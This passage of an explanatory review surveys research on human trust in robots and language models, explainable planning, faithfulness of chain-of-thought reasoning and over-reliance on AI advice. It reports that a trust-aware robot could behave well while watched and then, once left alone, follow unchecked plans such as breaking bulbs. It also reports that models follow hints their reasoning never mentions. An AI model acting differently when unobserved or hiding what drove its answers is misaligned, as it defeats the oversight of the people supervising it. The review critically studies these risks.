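They tested this policy with 79 students, who each supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, students could watch the robot or label images for extra points. By the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with one that chose between the two kinds of plan at random, and 0.39 with one that always took its best route.

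The trust-aware robot also had a much lower average total cost than one that always conformed, 156 compared with 3,170. Most of this gap appears to come from one task. Students whose trust reached the highest level saw a task in which the expected route cost the robot 500 and its best route cost 19. Six rounds of conforming on that task would cost 3,000. In the other three tasks, conforming cost only 2 to 9 more than the best route, so a robot whose detours were all of this more ordinary size would save far less.

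The researchers also excluded students who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, since they had seen too little of its behaviour. But the theory predicts that people who trust a robot will stop watching it, so this rule may have excluded some of the people the theory describes best.

### Is the trust deserved?

Zahedi, Verma and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the robot's own model is correct, in which case nothing is lost when the supervisor stops watching. But if the model is wrong, the supervisor stops watching because the robot behaved well under observation, and the robot then uses a plan that nobody has checked.

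The robot that breaks light bulbs to darken a room could do this without intending to mislead anyone. It adjusts the blinds for a few weeks, until people trust it enough to leave it alone, and then breaks the bulbs because that is easier. People return to a dark room and trust the robot a little more, at least until someone discovers the broken bulbs. The researchers suggest adding a small chance that an unwatched robot fails, with a large penalty, so that it doesn't aim for complete trust. Someone would still have to estimate that chance, and they can't get it from the robot's model if nobody knows what the model leaves out.

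Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, define what it would mean for trust to be deserved. A person considers several models that the robot might have, each with some probability. Their trust depends on how likely they think the robot is to do the job acceptably, averaged over those models. It is at the right level when this equals the robot's actual chance of success:

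sum of P(success | M) × P(M) over every model M the person considers = P(success | M^R).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a robot can lift heavy blocks, and that if it can, it would succeed 90% of the time. They therefore give it a 45% chance of succeeding. If the robot can lift heavy blocks, they trust it too little, and seeing it lift one would correct this. The definition gives designers a better goal than maximizing trust. But its right-hand side depends on M^R, the robot's own model, so if that model is wrong, trust that counts as appropriate may still be too high.

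They also ran an experiment in which 123 people rated their trust in a robot before and after watching a video of it. In one task, the robot had to put a purple block in a bowl in the easiest way. One purple block was within easy reach, and another was underneath some red blocks. People who saw the robot move the red blocks and take the purple block from underneath trusted it more afterwards, although their opinion of how it worked hardly changed. The students who supervised a robot that always took its surprising best route also showed no significant loss of trust over ten rounds.

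Surprising behaviour may therefore reduce trust in an agent less than trust-aware planning assumes, at least when the agent does its job and little is at stake. If so, conforming is less necessary, but trust is also a poor guide to whether an agent needs watching. In another of the videos, the robot was supposed to help the viewer's friend win a block-stacking competition but stacked the blocks for the friend's rival instead. Trust fell among the 18 people who saw this, but the drop was not statistically significant. With so few people, a real drop could easily have gone undetected, but some may have given the robot credit for stacking blocks well.

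## How can an agent explain decisions it does not make in human concepts?

The Fetch can explain why it tucks its arm because "arm tucked" is both a fact in its planning model and a phrase people understand. The methods so far all assume a shared vocabulary like this. That assumption is fair when experts have written the planning model, but many agents now learn from data or experience, and most users can't understand these agents' internal representations.

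*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem using Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character collects treasure while avoiding traps and enemies. In one scene, the character has to reach a key, but a skull on the lowest level is in the way. The agent's plan is to climb down, jump over the skull and go on to the key. Someone watching asks why the character doesn't just keep walking left.

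The agent can run this suggestion in a simulator of the game and see that it fails. But it represents each moment of the game as an image or as the contents of the console's memory, so it has no words for the reason. It could show the person the failed attempt, but they might still not see why it failed.

### Using the person's own words

Sreedharan and colleagues get the missing vocabulary from people. They don't change how the agent makes decisions, and they need only a simulator from it. Given a state and an action, the simulator returns the next state and the cost, or reports a failure.

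1. People list concepts that they think matter in the game, such as "on a ladder", "holding the key" or "skull on the left". Each concept is either true or false at any moment.
2. For each concept, they supply examples of game states where it is true and where it is false. A program learns a *classifier* from these examples, which can then say whether the concept holds in a new state.
3. The person suggests a different plan, the foil.
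4. The agent runs the foil in the simulator to find out whether it fails or merely costs more than the agent's own plan. If the foil is at least as good, the agent can switch to it.
5. The agent tries the foil's actions in other states, and uses the classifiers to work out which concepts account for the failure or the cost.

When a foil fails, the agent looks for a missing precondition. It starts with all the concepts that are false in the state where the action failed, including negative ones such as "no skull on the left". It then samples other states and tries the same action there. If the character can walk left without holding the key, the agent rules out holding the key as a precondition. Once only "no skull on the left" remains, the agent can tell the person that walking left requires there to be no skull on the left, and that there is one there now.

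When a foil works but costs too much, the agent looks for a concept that makes one of its actions expensive. The researchers added an attack action to the game, so that a person could ask why the character doesn't attack the skull instead of jumping over it. For any set of concepts, the agent estimates the least that an action can cost when they are all true:

C_abs({c₁, …, c_k}, a) = the lowest cost of action a in any state where c₁, …, c_k all hold.

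In the example, attacking costs at least 500 whenever there is a skull on the left, while the agent's whole plan costs 20. For a foil with several steps, the agent adds up these minimum costs until they exceed the cost of its own plan. It begins with one concept per action and uses more only if it has to, which keeps the explanation short.

The agent samples only states close to those in its plan or the foil, so it doesn't have to describe the whole game. The rule it gives the person may therefore not hold on other levels of the game.

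### How sure the agent can be

A concept might be true in every successful state that the agent has sampled just by coincidence, especially if it is true nearly everywhere. The agent therefore calculates how confident it should be. Suppose it gives a concept a probability q of being a precondition, and the concept is true in a fraction p of all states. If the action then works in a state where the concept is true, the new probability is

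q / (q + p(1 − q)).

If q starts at 0.5, one such observation raises it to 0.91 for a concept that is true in 10% of states, but only to 0.53 for a concept that is true in 90% of states. Ten observations raise q for the more common concept only to 0.74. "No skull on the left" is presumably of the second kind, because most places in the game have no skull nearby.

So far, this assumes that the classifiers never make mistakes. If one wrongly reports a skull on the left in a state where the character can walk left, the agent will rule out the correct explanation. With imperfect classifiers, the agent instead lowers a concept's probability when it sees evidence against it, and drops the concept only once the probability falls below a threshold. This needs an estimate of how often each classifier is wrong. If the estimate is too low, the agent will be too confident in its explanations.

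The agent may also cross off every concept, which means the list lacks the one it needs. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest showing the person the state where the action failed next to one where it worked, and asking what is present only in the second. The agent can then show the person more states where the action worked to check the answer. This helps if the person knows the concept but forgot to mention it. If the agent has learned to use something that people have no word for, it would have to teach them the concept first, and Sreedharan and colleagues knew of no general way to do that.

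A gap in the vocabulary is harder to notice when another concept happens to fit the samples. The agent then gives a wrong explanation in the person's own terms. The 2020 paper warns that explanations built from people's own concepts can easily confirm what they already believe, which is one reason to attach a probability to each explanation.

### Tests with two games

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on four failing foils from Montezuma's Revenge, using concepts they had chosen themselves. They also tested it on modified versions of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In one version, the player has to turn on a switch before pushing the box. In others, pushing has ten times the usual action cost when the switch is off or when the player stands on certain cells. Graduate students who had tried these puzzles supplied the concepts for them.

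The search found the correct concept every time. For one Montezuma foil, though, the confidence was only 0.511, because the concept was so common that seeing it in successful states was weak evidence. The answer was better supported than this, because the search had eliminated all the alternatives after about 100 samples. A user who saw only the number might reasonably ignore a correct explanation.

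These were favourable conditions, since the classifiers were more than 99% accurate and the vocabulary included the right answer. The tests don't show how well the method would work with vaguer concepts or a vocabulary that left out the important one.

The researchers then showed 40 students two explanations of why a foil was worse. One gave the missing precondition or the concept that raised the cost, and the other gave only the failed action or listed the cost of each step. The students preferred the concept-based explanation in 19 of 20 cases for preconditions and 16 of 20 for costs, but they rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at only 3.2 to 3.5 out of 5.

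Another 60 students played the Sokoban puzzle with the switch. Whenever they tried something impossible, they had to start again and saw either a concept-based explanation or a *saliency map*, an image that highlights the areas an AI agent would focus on. The researchers excluded 12 students who didn't confirm that they had looked at the explanation.

| Explanation | Students | Average time to finish | Average steps |
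|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-based | 23 | 44 seconds | 36 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134 seconds | 53 |

The maps highlighted the switch, but they couldn't show that the player had to turn it on. The written explanation stated this rule, which was what the players needed. The study therefore shows that words can teach the rules of a puzzle better than highlighting can. It didn't test whether words also help people understand an agent's choices.

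### Sound explanations and satisfying ones

Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish *soundness* from satisfaction because people can prefer an explanation that isn't true. In their example, a bank's system tells an applicant that it refused their loan because they had no collateral. If this explanation is sound, lack of collateral really was the reason, and the system should approve the loan once the applicant provides some. The explanation is satisfying if the applicant is content with it, and they may be content with a misleading explanation if it matches what they want to hear. The book also describes a hypothetical system that uses the language model GPT-3 to write plausible reasons for its decisions. Applicants might be happy with these reasons, but they could provide everything the system asked for and still not get the loan.

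By this standard, even a true explanation can fall short. The concept-based method gives only one missing precondition, because studies of how people explain things suggest that people prefer selective explanations. A Fetch robot using this method might say that it can't move because its arm isn't tucked. But if someone tucked the arm by hand, the robot still couldn't move, because its torso would be up. The explanation would have to mention both the arm and the torso to pass the loan test.

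The method also explains why the foil is worse in the simulator, rather than how the agent chose its plan. The researchers assume that the agent makes good decisions given what the simulator predicts. But an agent might simply have learned to jump whenever it reached that spot. It would then jump even if the skull were gone, so the skull would not be the reason for its choice.

### Does a language model's reasoning determine its answer?

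Language models have a large human vocabulary, and many write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a *chain of thought* or *reasoning trace*. A trace reads like an explanation but may not be a sound one. For example, a model that processes loan applications could write about collateral while basing its decision on the applicant's postcode.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions that a faithful trace should meet:

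- It is *sufficient* if it determines the answer.
- It is *complete* if it includes everything in the question that influenced the answer.
- It is *necessary* if changing it would change the answer.

Some experiments test whether a model's stated reasoning is complete by adding a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025), cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), found that models often follow such hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines another gap, between open-weight models' reasoning and their final answers. Someone who sees only the answer could miss an influence that the reasoning mentions.

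Du and colleagues also measured how much each step of a model's reasoning affects its answer. They stopped the model after each step, had it finish its response 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about a possible mistake. The first made no difference, but the second raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%.

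They then gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 moral questions about people who, by strong consensus, had behaved badly. A hint suggested that the person had done nothing wrong. The model agreed with this view 37% of the time without the hint and 95% of the time with it. At least one step clearly changed the likely answer in 58% of responses without the hint, but in only 15% of responses with it. In most of the other responses with the hint, the model was no longer really deciding as it wrote, even if it mentioned the hint.

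A step can matter even if it scores zero on this measure, which detects only steps that change the odds of reaching the answer. For example, if a model always works out the same subtotal at some point in a calculation, writing that subtotal down doesn't change the odds, even though the answer depends on it.

Du and colleagues also tested whether a reader could find these turning points in the text. They trained other language models to find them and looked at the 0.5% of steps that the better models ranked as most important. On problems like those used in training, 55–60% of these steps were turning points when the final answer was wrong, but only 8–16% when it was right. Part of this difference may come from wrong answers that appear suddenly in the last step, where they are easy to spot. Models without this training did much worse. All the reasoning came from small models working mostly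 on mathematics, so the figures may differ for larger models. But the results suggest that even a careful reader can't reliably tell which steps led to a correct answer.

A model can also reach a correct answer through reasoning that contains mistakes. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) checked a model's reasoning on school mathematics problems of increasing depth. The reasoning was invalid for 0.5% of correct answers at depth 15 and 31.6% at depth 23. Some errors could be found only by comparing the reasoning with the original problem, such as a step that used a quantity it shouldn't have. Training on correct reasoning traces still made the model more accurate on unfamiliar problems, so reasoning can help a model without being a valid argument for its answer.

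*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a similar position. It accepts that the written steps help produce the answer and that people can sometimes read them as a logical argument, but it denies that they faithfully explain the computation behind the answer. It describes the steps as more like notes that the model uses as it works.

### The most useful traces can be the hardest to read

Reasoning that helps a model may not help a person. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) compared the two uses in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* They trained four small language models to answer questions about events that happened at the same time, using four kinds of reasoning as training material. The first was the original reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a larger model. The second and third were summaries of this reasoning and explanations of R1's answers, both written by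 GPT-4o-mini. The fourth was a set of relevant facts that a program picked out from the text.

R1's original reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, while the program's traces were among the least useful. For each kind of trace, a separate group of 25 people then rated how easy it was to follow, out of 5, and how mentally demanding it was.

| Reasoning | Easy to follow | Mentally demanding |
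|---|---|---|
| R1's original reasoning | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Facts picked out by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, calls correctness and readability a potential "albatross" for a model's performance. This comparison can't establish that, because R1's reasoning is also much longer than the other kinds, and the extra detail may be what helps the smaller models. The results do show that reasoning doesn't have to be easy to read to be useful for training.

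The ratings also show that people can find an unsound explanation very satisfying. They gave the program's traces 4.86 out of 5 for helping them understand why the model reached its conclusion, even though no model had reasoned that way. The program had selected the facts that supported the correct answer.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use reasoning traces only to improve a model's performance and should produce separate explanations for people. Separate explanations would be easier to read, but they would have even less connection to whatever determined the answer, and someone would still have to check that they were sound.

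### The case for taking the explanations seriously

The loan example suggests a way to check a model's reasoning. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a test that changes whatever was decisive according to the model's reasoning. The reasoning passes if the model's answer changes as the reasoning implies.

A single test can mislead, however, because a language model may give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this randomness. It also notes that asking a model to explain itself can make its answers worse, so the request may affect the decision being explained.

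*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related test to thousands of cases. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. A second model then predicted what the first would decide in a similar case that differed in one or two details, such as the patient's age. It predicted once with the explanation and once without. If the explanation states the first model's real criteria, it should make the predictions more accurate.

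The researchers measured the improvement as a fraction of the largest one possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score would be 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so the best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The researchers drew the same conclusions when they used the models' reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users.

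A model's own explanations were also more helpful than those from other models that had made the same decision, even stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that models have some knowledge of how they decide. The result is also a reason to be wary of having a separate model write the explanations, as GPT-4o-mini did for R1.

This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the models' decisions. It is compatible with Du and colleagues' findings, because an explanation can include the right criteria without showing which step determined the answer. But the predictions came from language models rather than people, and even with the best explanations, about two-thirds of the original prediction error remained.

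Some explanations also made predictions worse. Between 5% and 15%, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

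The principle sounds reasonable, and a reader couldn't tell from the first explanation that the sex of the victims mattered. They could find out only by changing the case and asking again. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less informative as models change. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its latest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

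## Do explanations make people's expectations more accurate?

Even a sound explanation does little good if the person who hears it still expects the wrong thing. Someone who learns why the Fetch tucks its arm might call the explanation helpful and still be surprised the next time it does. Whether the explanation worked depends on what we measure, and studies often confuse four different outcomes.

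| Outcome | What it would mean for the person watching the Fetch |
|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | They say it was clear and helpful |
| Judging one decision correctly | They can tell that the plan with the tuck is the best one |
| Predicting the agent's next behaviour | They expect a tuck tomorrow, when the robot carries a cup instead of a block |
| Relying on the agent only when it is right | They leave the robot alone, but stop it if it starts to drive with its arm out |

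A person can do well on one of these and badly on another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) similarly distinguishes between explanations of language models that seem plausible to people and those that help them do something. Both qualities differ from faithfulness, which concerns the model rather than the person.

### Liking an explanation

Users' ratings of explanations are easy to collect and usually positive. *MetaExplainer* (2025) describes a system that gives users several types of explanation. More than 90% of the 20 participants responded positively when asked whether the system had helped them trust the AI and satisfied their curiosity. But that figure appears to include neutral answers, and participants still had doubts about how the system worked, which made some hesitant to use it for decisions.

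Much of the research on trust also depends on what people say. The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) selected 90 studies from 1,305. Sixty of the 90 measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires, and the rest used methods such as interviews and observation.

Higher ratings can even be a sign that people rely too much on an AI system. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who could explore explanations overrelied on the system. The paper suggests this was partly because they felt they understood the system better, found the explanations more useful and trusted the system more.

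### Can people follow a correction to a map?

After a model reconciliation explanation, people should be able to see that the agent's plan is the best one, and we can test this without asking them how they feel. Chakraborti and colleagues did so in two studies with a mock search-and-rescue task. Both studies used the same 12 pairs of maps, and the maps in each pair differed in where rubble blocked the way.

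In the first study, people took the robot's place. They saw the true map with a route drawn on it, next to their teammate's faulty map. They then marked corrections on the faulty map to convince the teammate that the route would work and that no other route was better. Twelve people had only these instructions, and ten others also had to use as little information as they could. The researchers excluded five more who had misunderstood the task. The participants were students aged 18 to 29, who each received $10 and explained all 12 routes.

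The first group mostly gave model patches, which correct every difference between the maps. The second group mostly gave minimally complete explanations, which make only the corrections needed for the route to look best. Chakraborti and colleagues reasonably conclude that people would prefer these shorter explanations when communication is limited, but the instructions had more or less called for them. The study is therefore better evidence that people can find a minimal explanation than that they would choose to give one. The first group also had little reason to leave anything out, because it had no time limit and the maps had few differences.

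People in both groups tended to agree that corrections to the map were necessary, but they were less sure that corrections were enough. Many added notes in their own words. Some compared the route with another that the teammate might have in mind, or worked out how much effort each would take. Others left out corrections that the teammate could infer after seeing what the robot did. For example, if the robot has driven down a corridor that the teammate's map shows as blocked by rubble, the teammate can work out that the rubble isn't there.

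In the second study, 27 people played the commander in the game that also tested the trade-off between explaining and conforming. They judged whether the robot's routes were the best ones. When players asked the robot to explain its own best route, they received a minimally complete explanation, a model patch or a plan patch, chosen at random. To discourage guessing, the researchers warned players that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, although none of the routes was impossible. Players could skip a map without a penalty and earn up to $10 on top of their $10 fee.

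Most players who asked for an explanation answered correctly afterwards, whichever kind of explanation they received. Most also agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

This result is encouraging, but the test was easier than it sounds. After a minimally complete explanation or a model patch, the right answer was always "best", so someone who took any explanation as a sign that the robot knew what it was doing would have answered correctly without reading it. The plan patches were a better test because, on four or five of the maps (the paper gives both numbers), they showed only that the route would work, and another route could still look better. Players usually recognised this, which suggests they had thought about the corrections.

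But the route was also the robot's best one on those maps. These players had reasoned correctly from an incomplete explanation and reached a false belief about the robot, which the analysis counted as a success. The study shows that people can follow corrections to a map, but whether their beliefs end up accurate depends on which corrections they get.

The study also had no group that judged the robot's routes without access to explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations improved people's answers. The robot had exact information about how the two maps differed, which a real robot would have to estimate. The paper's counts are also hard to reconcile, because it reports how often people asked for explanations over 447 routes, but 27 people with 12 maps each would have seen only 324.

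The game also didn't test prediction, because every map was new. Minimal explanations might not do well on such a test, because a mistake they leave uncorrected may matter for a later route. A model patch would prevent this, though it takes longer to read. Since players received both kinds of explanation, the researchers could have compared them by asking players where the robot would go next on the same map.

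### Do people know when a language model is right?

People who use a language model have to judge an answer from the text that comes with it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in such answers with the models' confidence, meaning the probability a model assigns to each answer it could give. Users don't normally see these probabilities.

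Each of the 301 participants, recruited online, read a model's answers to 40 questions, with its explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered difficult multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects, while GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

People's confidence can go wrong in two ways. The first is poor *calibration*. If someone is 80% confident in each of a set of answers, about 80% of them should be correct. To measure the error, the researchers sorted the answers into bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy:

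calibration error = sum over all bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − accuracy|.

The second is poor *discrimination*, or failing to tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who says "60%" every time is perfectly calibrated if 60% of the answers are right, but they can't tell which ones. We can measure discrimination by how often a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

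| Model and type of question | Discrimination, using the model's confidence | Discrimination, using people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were only slightly better than chance. They were also less well calibrated than the models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mostly because they were too confident.

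A second experiment compared long explanations, short explanations, and answers accompanied only by a phrase such as "I am not sure". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence, and the analysis favoured no real difference between them.

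The wording of an explanation helped more than its length. When the researchers looked only at cases where the explanation sounded as confident as the model was, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. This selection simulates a model that reports its own uncertainty accurately, though nobody in the experiment used one.

Although people judged the model more accurately, their own answers still didn't improve. On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When it differed, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They needed help from someone who knew the subject, and honest wording could only show them when to look for it.

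All three models are now old. The researchers also chose questions that spread the models' confidence evenly, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. People who use a current model for everyday questions will see far fewer mistakes, and the gap may be much larger or smaller. The finding about length is probably more durable because it concerns how people read, but it also needs testing with newer models.

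### From one answer to the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) comes closer to testing prediction. In its survey, people first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

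For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. This is sensible, since a correct answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. A small language model trained on the survey could predict fairly well which pairs would change people's estimates. It also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

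Language models fail on different problems than people do. Llama-2 70B worked out which position a football player ended up in after several swaps, then got a nearly identical problem wrong. Anyone who had seen a colleague solve the first would expect them to solve the second.

Misplaced expectations can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models. The first can do only arithmetic, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user correctly sees the first model's limits and gives it only arithmetic problems, so all its answers are right. The same user sees the second model solve multivariable calculus problems, the hardest of the three kinds, and so gives it all three in equal numbers. A third of its answers are wrong, even though it can do everything the first model can.

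To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations matched each model's performance. If *b* is the probability that a person gives to a correct answer, and *y* is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the score is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b).

The score is then scaled between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more weight on the questions that the model gets wrong, which suits people who would use a model only if they were very sure of it. Among eight models, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) for users who needed to be at least 50% sure, but the worst for users who needed to be 99% sure.

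This second result has attracted attention because it suggests that stronger models can mislead people more. But the differences are tiny, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and the other seven models between 0.381 and 0.392. The expectations also came from the model trained on the survey, not directly from people. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4's greater ability gave cautious users no advantage in knowing when to use it.

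People in the survey saw answers, and the researchers didn't test whether explanations would have improved their predictions. Vafa and colleagues suggest this as a topic for later work. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations made predictions more accurate, but other language models made those predictions, so it is still unknown whether people would gain as much.

### Better decisions without better judgement

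If people can't tell when an agent is right, they can't rely on it appropriately. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting right advice. Many studies measure only how often people's final decisions are correct, which can hide a rise in over-reliance.

Suppose an agent answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time. People accept 80% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, and choose the opposite for the rest. They are then correct on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the questions. If adding explanations raises both acceptance rates to 95%, people are correct on 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%. Their decisions are more accurate, but they now catch only one in twenty of the agent's mistakes instead of one in five.

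In many experiments before 2025, explanations seem to have made people rely more on AI systems without improving their final decisions. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations based on rules or examples often had this effect, even when the system's predictions were incorrect. The results depend on the kind of explanation and on whether the system is right. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a 2023 study of income predictions in which examples made people more accurate when the system was right. When it was wrong, explanations that listed the important features tended to increase over-reliance.

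*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the clearest tests with language models. The researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT to see which features of its responses affected their trust. They then ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented model called Theta. They varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

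The explanations were supporting details, such as the facts behind an answer, and did not describe how the model had reached it. They made people rely more on Theta, whether it was right or wrong. With explanations, people were also more confident in their own answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

Sources had a better effect than explanations. They reduced reliance on incorrect answers and increased reliance on correct ones, though by less than explanations did. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or there was no explanation. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and the researchers hadn't added the contradictions deliberately, so something else about those three questions could have reduced reliance.

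### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations often fail to prevent over-reliance because people weigh the effort of checking an AI system against what they stand to gain. In earlier experiments, checking the explanation often took about as much effort as doing the task alone, so people skipped it.

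As a simplified example, suppose that a system is wrong 20% of the time and that each mistake costs you 10 cents. Checking every answer saves 2 cents per answer on average, so it is worth doing only if the effort bothers you less than losing 2 cents would. Checking can become worthwhile if an explanation makes it easier or if the reward for being right is larger.

In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system. The system suggested an exit, which was wrong about a fifth of the time. For some people, it also highlighted its path through the maze. If the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

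Without explanations, people accepted more wrong exits in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in either, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium mazes. It reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes (50 by 50 squares), where following the coloured line was still quick even though solving the maze alone was slow.

The same path written out in words ("left, left, up, right"), which people had to trace step by step, was no better than no explanation. In another version, the path stopped or changed colour where it crossed a wall, and people accepted even fewer wrong exits. Only 31 people saw these last two designs, so the size of that effect is uncertain. Larger payments for correct answers also reduced over-reliance, which supports the view that people choose how much to check.

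This account also fits the results from Kim and colleagues. Supporting facts make an answer look better and give readers more to check. A link gives them somewhere to check it, and they can notice a contradiction, such as a line that goes through a wall, without knowing the subject. Most wrong explanations are harder to spot. A fluent but mistaken account of a point of law may contain nothing that an ordinary reader could recognise as false.

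The corrections used in model reconciliation have a similar weakness. A person can easily understand "Moving requires a tucked arm" and quickly see that it justifies the tuck, but can't easily check that it is true. They have to trust the robot, look in the manual, or let the robot drive with its arm out and see what happens.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people can check the evidence with one click. In the study, 208 people assessed eight claims with an AI fact-checking system. For each claim, they saw the system's verdict and how certain it was, and could open the two documents it had used. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. The system was wrong on half of the claims, so simply accepting more verdicts would not have made people more accurate.

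One group also saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the system's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents. The third instead saw a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the certainty.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
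| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Rated helpfulness, out of 5 | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |

People rated both kinds of explanation as more helpful, but neither significantly changed when they used the verdict. The rates at which people used right and wrong verdicts differed by 37 to 39 percentage points in all three groups. The explanations may have saved some effort, since people who had them opened fewer documents and did about as well.

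People over-relied on explanations in earlier studies but not in this one, and Warren and colleagues think the evidence is why. That is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't confirm it. The study was also too small to detect small effects, and participants could choose more research without anyone having to do it, whereas in real work someone would.

The paper's figures on trust are another reason to be cautious about questionnaires. Across all participants, those who trusted the system more also used its verdicts more, but the paper reports the opposite within each of the three groups. These findings can hardly both be right, because the groups used the verdicts at such similar rates.

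People can also rely on a model too little. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes earlier work in which some people hesitated to accept predictions from models that were much more accurate than humans, even when the predictions came with explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when a person's trust is low, in the hope of correcting under-reliance without encouraging over-reliance at other times. This would require measuring the person's trust and determining whether low trust was justified.

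### What a single session leaves out

The evidence is uneven across the four outcomes, and it is weakest for the one closest to the idea of a mental model.

| Outcome | What experiments have shown | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | People usually rate explanations as helpful | Evidence that higher ratings go with better judgement |
| Judging one decision | People can use corrections to a map to judge a robot's route | Comparisons with no explanation, and robots that have to estimate what people believe |
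| Predicting the next behaviour | People generalise from a language model's answers in regular ways that are often wrong | Direct tests of whether explanations improve people's predictions |
| Relying only when the agent is right | Explanations often increase reliance on right and wrong advice alike, but can reduce over-reliance when they make mistakes easy to see | Tests in real work, where both checking and mistakes have a cost |

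Nearly all of this evidence comes from short encounters. People typically spent about 12 minutes on the survey about language models, 20 minutes on the mazes and 30 minutes on the fact-checking. Even the study of trust-aware planning, which followed people's trust as it grew, lasted only ten rounds.

Model reconciliation especially needs longer studies. Chakraborti and colleagues left minimally monotonic explanations, which later learning can't undo, out of their experiments because they matter mainly over long periods. A useful study could give one group minimal explanations and another group fuller ones, then ask both a few weeks later to predict what the robot will do in a new building. The group given fuller explanations might predict better because more of their mistakes had been corrected, or worse because they had forgotten the explanations.

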